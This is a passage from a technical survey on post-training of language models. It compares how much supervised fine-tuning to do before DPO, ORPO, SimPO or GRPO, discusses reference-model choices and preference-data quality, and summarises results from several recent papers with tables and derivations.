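The amount of SFT also depends on how many times the model sees each example, which Li and colleagues varied in their work on security flaws. They trained Qwen3-4B on analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, after a third model had removed the incorrect ones. They saved the model after different numbers of SFT epochs, up to five, and started DPO, ORPO or GRPO from the saved versions.

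A model succeeded only if it found the flaw in a piece of code and recognised that the repaired version no longer had it, so a model that called everything unsafe, or everything safe, would score zero.

More SFT helped both preference methods. Starting from the five-epoch model instead of the one-epoch model raised the success rate by 34.9% in relative terms for DPO and 14.5% for ORPO. ORPO did better than DPO when both started from the one-epoch model, but DPO did better after more SFT.

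Much of DPO's gain probably came directly from the better SFT model. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 16.9% for their best DPO model and 15.0% for SFT alone. If the best DPO model started from five epochs of SFT, the one that started from one epoch must have reached about 12.6%. In that case, stopping SFT early and adding DPO was worse than continuing SFT without DPO.

GRPO followed a different pattern. Without SFT, it did much worse than with any amount of SFT. But starting from five epochs of SFT gave a success rate 9.1% lower, in relative terms, than starting from three. The share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts also dropped sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that too much SFT left the model exploring too few different analyses.

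### From small models to large ones

Finding the best amount of SFT by trial and error takes a lot of compute for a large model, because every new split means repeating both stages. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could find a good split on a small model and reuse it on a large one. They used the same four tasks and five SFT shares as Raghavendra and colleagues, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

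A share counted as acceptable if its score came within a chosen percentage of the best. With a tolerance of 10%, the acceptable shares covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. A developer with at least 5,000 examples, the minimum for this analysis, therefore has considerable freedom in choosing a share. Shares that worked well on a small model usually worked well on a larger one too, but the single best share carried over less reliably.

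The acceptable range also tended to widen as models grew, but this doesn't necessarily mean that large models are less sensitive to the split. The tolerance is a percentage of the best score, so a split can lose 2 points and still be acceptable when the best score is 20%, and 8 points when it is 80%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores may explain the widening, and that a wider range on the large model makes it easier for shares from the small model to carry over.

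Both budget studies trained the models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. LoRA restricts how far a model can change, so it may also alter how much SFT the model needs. In the GPT-2 experiments, switching from full training to LoRA lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.2 percentage points, more than any difference between the SFT and DPO schedules.

### When SFT goes too far

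SFT can make a model's answers to the same problem too similar. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 10%, but with 16 attempts per problem, the first solves about 81% of problems at least once and the second still solves only 10%. Reinforcement learning can learn from the difference between successful and failed attempts on most problems with the first model, but on none with the second.

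*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this loss in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Ordinary SFT on 100,000 mathematics solutions raised average accuracy from 21.0% to 23.5%, but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 64.1% to 55.5%.

They attribute such losses to giving every token in the examples equal weight in training, even those the original model rates as very unlikely. PriFT reduces the influence of those tokens. PriFT-prob weights each token by its probability under the original model. PriFT-mass trains on a token only if at least half of the original model's probability lies on tokens no more likely than it. They compared both with ordinary SFT and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights tokens by their probability under the current model and so keeps reinforcing tokens that are already likely.

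The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B-Base before and after reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The original model averaged 29.9% accuracy and solved 66.4% of problems at least once in 16 attempts.

| Starting method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Solved in 16 attempts, before | Solved in 16 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
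| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

Ordinary SFT produced the worst model before reinforcement learning, but that model gained the most from it and ended up solving as many problems in 16 attempts as any other. The variety it had lost was evidently recoverable. DFT produced a much better model before reinforcement learning, with little room to improve. So neither the score before reinforcement learning nor the gain from it reliably predicts the final result. No run started reinforcement learning from the original model, so the comparison can't show whether any of these warm starts was better than none.

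PriFT would be a poor choice for a developer who wants to reverse a strong preference. In the two-answer example, PriFT-prob would give A a weight of 0.001, so raising A's probability to 0.1 would take about 4,800 units of time instead of 4.8. PriFT-mass would ignore A. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues acknowledge that low weights can suppress useful learning in unfamiliar subjects, and they leave for future work the tasks that the original model supports poorly.

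SFT doesn't always reduce variety. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within several attempts for all three models tested. Those models had already been instruction-tuned and were trained on a different set of solutions, and either could explain the difference.

In the same experiments, SFT also made some models worse outside mathematics. On six benchmarks of general reasoning, knowledge, safety and instruction following, it lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 47.3 to 41.1 and that of the 7B version from 54.1 to 52.7, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved slightly. The paper proposes a penalty for changing how each weight matrix acts along the directions it amplifies most, which leaves the other directions free to change. With this penalty, the 7B model scored 53.4 on the six benchmarks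 and did better in mathematics than after ordinary SFT. The paper reports that reinforcement learning from this starting point gave final results better than or competitive with those from other starting points.

### When the new starting point is wrong

SFT can also teach the model a bad habit that preference training then has to undo. Li and colleagues compared two ways of preparing SFT examples. In the first, the larger model analysed the code without help, and they kept only the correct analyses. In the second, called rationalisation, the larger model saw the known flaw and the repair before writing its explanation. Models trained on the first kind of example succeeded about three times as often as models trained on the second.

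The rationalised examples taught the smaller model to state facts it couldn't have worked out from the code. On new code, it invented flaw types and identification numbers. Li and colleagues also tested two earlier training recipes that combined rationalised examples with preference training. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 7.5% before training to 5.4% with one recipe and 4.6% with the other. Preference training evidently didn't repair the damage, though the recipes differed in other ways too.

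The same risk applies to values, because SFT can set the model's stance before preference training begins. If the SFT examples lower the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.001, every advantage in the first table becomes a disadvantage.

### Why extra SFT helped DPO but hurt GRPO

The opposite effects of more SFT in the security study make sense because the methods need varied answers at different stages. Before DPO, Li and colleagues sampled eight analyses per piece of code from the SFT model and paired good ones with bad ones. DPO then trained on this fixed set. A better SFT model could supply better analyses for the preferred side of each pair, and losing some variety did little harm as long as the eight samples still included a good one and a bad one.

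GRPO depends on the model continuing to find good analyses throughout training, which is harder when its attempts are too alike. Li and colleagues also set GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so GRPO couldn't benefit from a better reference model as DPO could.

DPO also changed its starting model less. It added about 2 percentage points to the SFT success rate, so its final result depended heavily on how good the SFT model was. GRPO, with a more detailed reward, reached 21.1%, so a starting model that restricted what it could find could lower its result more. These results come from one small model and one task. DPO's results were still improving at the longest SFT tested, so they don't show how many SFT epochs would be too many for DPO.

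## What else makes preference training depend less on the starting model?

SFT moves the model closer to the target before preference training begins. A developer can also keep the starting model and change the preference pairs or the loss. Better pairs mainly help when the data lack good responses, and a different loss mainly helps when training stops changing the model too early.

### When fresh samples help

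Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when a model needs to train on its own fresh responses and when a fixed dataset is enough. They proposed that the answer depends on whether the highest-reward responses are common or rare under the reference model, and on how well the preference pairs cover that model, which they judge by the probability it gives to the responses in the pairs.

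They tested on-policy sampling and a push against rejected responses, which they call a negative gradient. PPO uses both, offline DPO uses only the negative gradient, and SFT on the chosen responses uses neither.

Their most controlled experiments with language models rewarded nothing but length, so they could follow the true reward throughout training.

| Task | Best responses | Preference pairs | Effect of fresher samples | DPO compared with SFT on chosen responses |
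|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Very short, rare under the model | Similar to the model's own responses | Faster learning, shorter responses | Much better |
| Mode Length | Of average length, common | Similar to the model's own responses | Little difference | About the same |
| Skew Length | Very short, rare under the model | 95% cut to short lengths | Larger advantage than in Min Length | Much better |

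To vary how fresh the samples were, they had the model write between 64 and 256 responses at a time but kept each PPO update at 64. With the larger batches, later updates used responses from an older version of the model. Training Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm with REINFORCE also led to a higher reward when the samples were fresher. In Min Length and Skew Length, the best method was an online form of DPO that combines both ingredients. The model writes several responses, and a reward model picks the chosen and rejected ones.

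Length is unusually easy to train, which is why these results seem to conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning stalls when good responses are rare. Every batch contains responses shorter than its average, so the model never has to find a very short one by luck. Suppose response lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. Only about one response in 6,300 is under 20 tokens, but the shortest of eight samples averages about 129. If training moves the mean to that length without changing the spread, the shortest of the next eight averages about 58, and one more round brings it below 20.

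The two-answer example has no such intermediate steps. Changing a model's stance might involve them, if the model gives some neutral answers and the reward model scores those higher than opposing ones, but Tajwar and colleagues didn't test a task like that.

Their theory has the same limit. They compare two ways of fitting a model $p$ to a target $q$. Supervised learning on the target's responses minimises the forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\|p)$, while on-policy reinforcement learning minimises a version of the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)$. If each response has its own logit, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by

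$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,p(y)\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)\right]$$

Tajwar and colleagues prove that the reverse update moves probability more aggressively in certain cases, such as when two responses are equally likely now but not under the target. Those cases don't include raising a rare answer above a common one. In the two-answer example, with a target of 0.999 for A, the first forward step raises A's logit relative to B's by $1.996\eta$. The first reverse step raises it by only $0.028\eta$, about 1/72 as much, because the factor $p(y)$ is tiny for A.

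### What on-policy pairs can't teach

On-policy pairs may include few or no examples of an answer the model rarely writes. If the model writes that answer once in a million times, a dataset of 60,000 on-policy pairs has about an 11% chance of containing it at all. Sampling more answers and keeping the best one doesn't help if the rare answer isn't among them.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) both state as a theorem that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This is slightly too strong, since likelihood displacement shows that an update can also affect responses outside the pair. Kim, Bai and colleagues themselves found that one update on a single pair raised the probability of a response with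 a similar meaning to the chosen one. It is safer to say that the data don't directly push the model towards an absent response.

The obvious solution is to get the chosen responses from a source other than the model being trained. In the two-answer example, suppose another model always supplies A as the chosen response and the model being trained supplies the rejected one. Then 99.9% of pairs contain one A and one B. With a beta of 0.1, the average first push towards A is about 0.05, compared with 0.0001 when the model being trained writes both answers and raters prefer A.

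Pan and colleagues show that this arrangement closely resembles SFT. If the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones, then for a small beta

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

Early in training, every pair has nearly the same weight. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses cancel on average, leaving the updates that raise the probability of chosen ones. This cancellation becomes less exact as the relative gains grow and the weights begin to differ.

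Pan and colleagues started from an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B with a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the best UltraFeedback responses raised this to 35.8% with further SFT and 37.6% with online DPO. When they trained on Open Assistant 2 instead, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%, respectively. This form of online DPO can therefore teach rare answers quickly for the same reason SFT can, but like SFT, it needs somebody to supply those answers.

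### Does the quality of the chosen response matter most?

Pan and colleagues also used DPO to train the same model on fixed pairs of varying quality. They scored several responses to each prompt with a reward model and sorted the responses into five levels. The table gives the length-corrected win rates.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
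| Best | Worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response shifted results by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response shifted them by at most 2.9. Better chosen responses usually also widen the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

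Good chosen responses clearly matter in these datasets, but nothing in the DPO loss guarantees that they matter most. Pan and colleagues derive the optimum when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The rejected distribution appears in the formula with the same exponent as the chosen one. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses are the reference model's own answers, so that $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model cancels out and the optimum is exactly $\pi_w$. The optimum then doesn't inherit the reference model's wrong ranking, although training may still take a long time to reach it.

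The experiments don't show how far DPO can move a model towards improbable responses. Pan and colleagues used general prompts and measured the quality of responses, not their probability under the starting model. Yan and colleagues found that a model's own solutions could be better training material than improbable ones from a dataset, so a developer may have to balance a response's quality against its probability.

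It is also unclear how much training against the rejected responses helps. Pan and colleagues got nearly the same result from SFT on the best responses as from DPO, while Tajwar and colleagues found DPO much better than SFT on the chosen responses. In their AlpacaFarm experiment, the reference model had written both responses in each pair, which limited how much it could learn from imitating the better one. That doesn't explain their UltraFeedback result, where DPO also did better even though the responses came from stronger models.

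A small amount of on-policy data helped more when the chosen responses were good. Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by using the model's own answers as rejected responses. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Doubling the on-policy share to 20% made almost no further difference.

Kim, Bai and colleagues studied best-of-$K$ sampling, in which the model writes $K$ responses and the best is paired with another sample. In a simplified model where each response is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, they find that this helps most when the distribution's mean is far from the target. Part of their argument compares upper bounds on the gradient, so it doesn't show that the gradient itself is larger, but their simulations support the conclusion. As with length, though, some samples are always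 closer to the target than others.

Their language-model experiment produced modest gains. They replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, and the resulting DPO model beat one trained on the original pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round with new samples raised this win rate to 58.6%.

Data can also affect likelihood displacement. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO made the chosen responses less probable for Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm but more probable for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They suspect that the UltraFeedback responses were easier to separate because they came from models of different ability. This explanation agrees with Razin and colleagues' view that similar responses cause displacement, but the two trained models also differed greatly in size.

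### Losses without a reference model

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds an SFT term and drops the reference model. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, give an objective equivalent to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

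The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term.

SimPO has no SFT term. It compares average log-probabilities per token and asks the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

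where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\gamma$ is the margin. Averaging stops long responses from starting far behind simply because they are long. Suppose the chosen response has 150 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, and the rejected one has 5 tokens with an average of −1.5. The chosen response is 142.5 behind in total log-probability but 0.5 ahead per token.

Both losses weight a pair by how the model ranks it now. DPO weights it by how far training has already moved it, which is why its updates fade before a badly wrong ranking flips. To see how much this matters, take DPO in the two-answer example and delete the reference model, which gives SimPO with a margin of zero. The time until the ranking flips becomes

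$$T = \frac{c}{\beta} + \frac{1-e^{-\beta c}}{\beta^2}$$

| Starting deficit $c$ | DPO, beta 0.1 | No reference, beta 0.1 | DPO, beta 1 | No reference, beta 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 47 | 42 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 6.9 | 169 | 119 | 1,005 | 7.9 |
| 50 | 15,241 | 599 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 51 |

With a beta of 1 and no reference model, the loss is the same as SFT in this example. ORPO with any positive $\lambda$ is faster still, because it adds a second push to the SFT term. Dropping the reference model removes the exponential slowdown. But the model still starts from the same weights and has to make up the whole deficit, so with a beta of 1, a model that starts 50 behind takes more than six times as long as one that starts 6.9 behind.

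Dropping the reference model also changes the optimum. In their study of reference models, Liu and colleagues show that the DPO loss without one corresponds to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \beta H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses are. If 60% of raters prefer A and beta is 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 98%, compared with about 5% when the reference model strongly favours B.

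However, rewarding entropy encourages variety of any kind, including gibberish. The KL penalty favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, and without it the model's fluency comes only from its starting weights. In that respect, a loss without a reference model depends on the starting model just as much, since training has to preserve abilities that the objective no longer protects.

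Liu and colleagues compared the two losses on Mistral 7B, starting from the same SFT weights and choosing the best beta for each. Training without the reference model gave higher ranking accuracy than DPO (69.7% vs. 60.5%), but a lower length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (12.8% vs. 16.3%) and responses about twice as long. Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they scaled down the reference term.

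The choice of beta can decide which method looks better. Liu and colleagues cite a win rate of 14.7% for ORPO in a comparable setting, which is better than their DPO result with the common beta of 0.1 (14.0%) but worse than their DPO result with a beta of 0.01.

ORPO's SFT term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, whereas SimPO's loss, like DPO's, allows that probability to fall (displacement). Training without a reference model does not guarantee large changes in behaviour, since SimPO moved stances less than DPO did in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues.

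### Reversing a habit with noisy labels

Alfano and colleagues tested these losses on a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk and now had to avoid using one leg. This is a useful test because the starting behaviour conflicts with the new preference. The original robot earned a reward of about 1,700 on the new task, and a robot trained for that task earned 3,900. Each of the 1,280 preference pairs contained one attempt by each robot, and some versions of the dataset had randomly flipped labels.

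| Method | Original labels | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3,287 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| DPO | 3,528 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 2,314 | −3,828 |

All four methods largely changed the habit when no labels were flipped. The pairs contained many demonstrations of the new gait, so no method had to discover it. SimPO did best with the original labels but collapsed when 30% were flipped. Alfano and colleagues attribute the better results of ORPO and SFT on noisy data to the SFT term, but they contradict themselves on whether SimPO had an SFT stage first, so the comparison doesn't clearly isolate the effect of that term.

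Another plausible reason is that a loss that pushes hardest on misranked pairs also pushes hardest on mislabelled ones. When Alfano and colleagues searched automatically for losses suited to noisy data, they found one that relies on the SFT term for misranked pairs and applies the preference term more strongly once the ranking is right. Such a loss makes it harder for a developer to reverse the model's rankings, because a misranked pair produces the same loss whether the label or the model is wrong.

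They also designed a loss for language models that starts as SFT and gradually turns into a preference loss with a fixed margin. With Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, its length-corrected win rates in three tests were 29.1%, 33.8% and 30.6%, compared with 31.0%, 32.8% and 29.5% for SFT followed by DPO. ORPO scored between 21% and 24%. The blended loss removes the need for a separate SFT stage, but it still trains on examples of good responses. The learning rate was 100 times smaller in the DPO stage, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

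### Choosing a different reference model

A developer who keeps the reference model can let the trained model move further from it by lowering beta, but lowering beta too far makes the writing worse. Liu and colleagues found one reason for this in Mistral 7B. The token that ends a response lost more probability than any other common token, especially with a small beta, so the model wrote longer responses. DPO's constraint applies to whole responses, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

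Another option is to use a stronger model as the reference. If the reference model favours A, the pair's weight starts above one half, because the starting model favours A less than the reference does. In the two-answer example, with a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that gives A a probability of 0.999, the ranking flips after 94 units of time instead of 169. The optimum also favours A even if only a narrow majority of raters prefer it.

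Liu and colleagues tried two stronger reference models, again choosing the best beta for each. The table shows length-corrected win rates.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 11.2% |

A stronger reference model helped only when it came from the same family as the model in training (Tulu 2 7B is based on Llama 2). Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models must be similar enough to be compatible, though four combinations are too few to establish this. The models evidently don't need to share a tokeniser, since Llama 3's differs from Tulu 2's.

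The largest gain may come partly from imitating the reference model. Mistral 7B reached 20.3% with a reference model that scored 20.6% on its own, and the best beta was 1, which keeps the trained model much closer to the reference than usual. A developer who has a stronger model from the same family could start from that model instead. None of these runs measured rankings or stances, so the faster reversal in the two-answer example is still a prediction.

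### Which remedy fits which obstacle

The remedies below have experimental support unless the table says otherwise.

| Obstacle | Remedies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Updates fade before a ranking flips | Smaller beta or no reference model (Liu and colleagues); treating the reference model as neutral on misranked pairs (Yuan and colleagues) | The distance from the starting weights, and the risk of worse writing |
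| The optimum has the wrong ranking | Smaller beta, a reference model closer to the target, or none (supported by algebra only) | The time needed to reach the new optimum |
| The data lack good responses | Chosen responses from a better source (Pan and colleagues) | The cost of obtaining them, and their low probability under the model |
| Samples go out of date during training | Fresh on-policy samples (Tajwar and colleagues) | Responses the model never writes |
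| Sampled responses all earn the same reward | A short round of SFT (Razin and colleagues); more attempts (Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues) | The need for examples or much more sampling |
| The chosen response loses probability | Removing pairs of similar responses (Razin and colleagues); an SFT term (Yuan); SquaredPO (Pipano and colleagues) | Chosen responses that may still be improbable |
| Pairs barely differ in the target value | Pairs with opposite stances (Bhatia and colleagues) | Uneven results across topics and methods |
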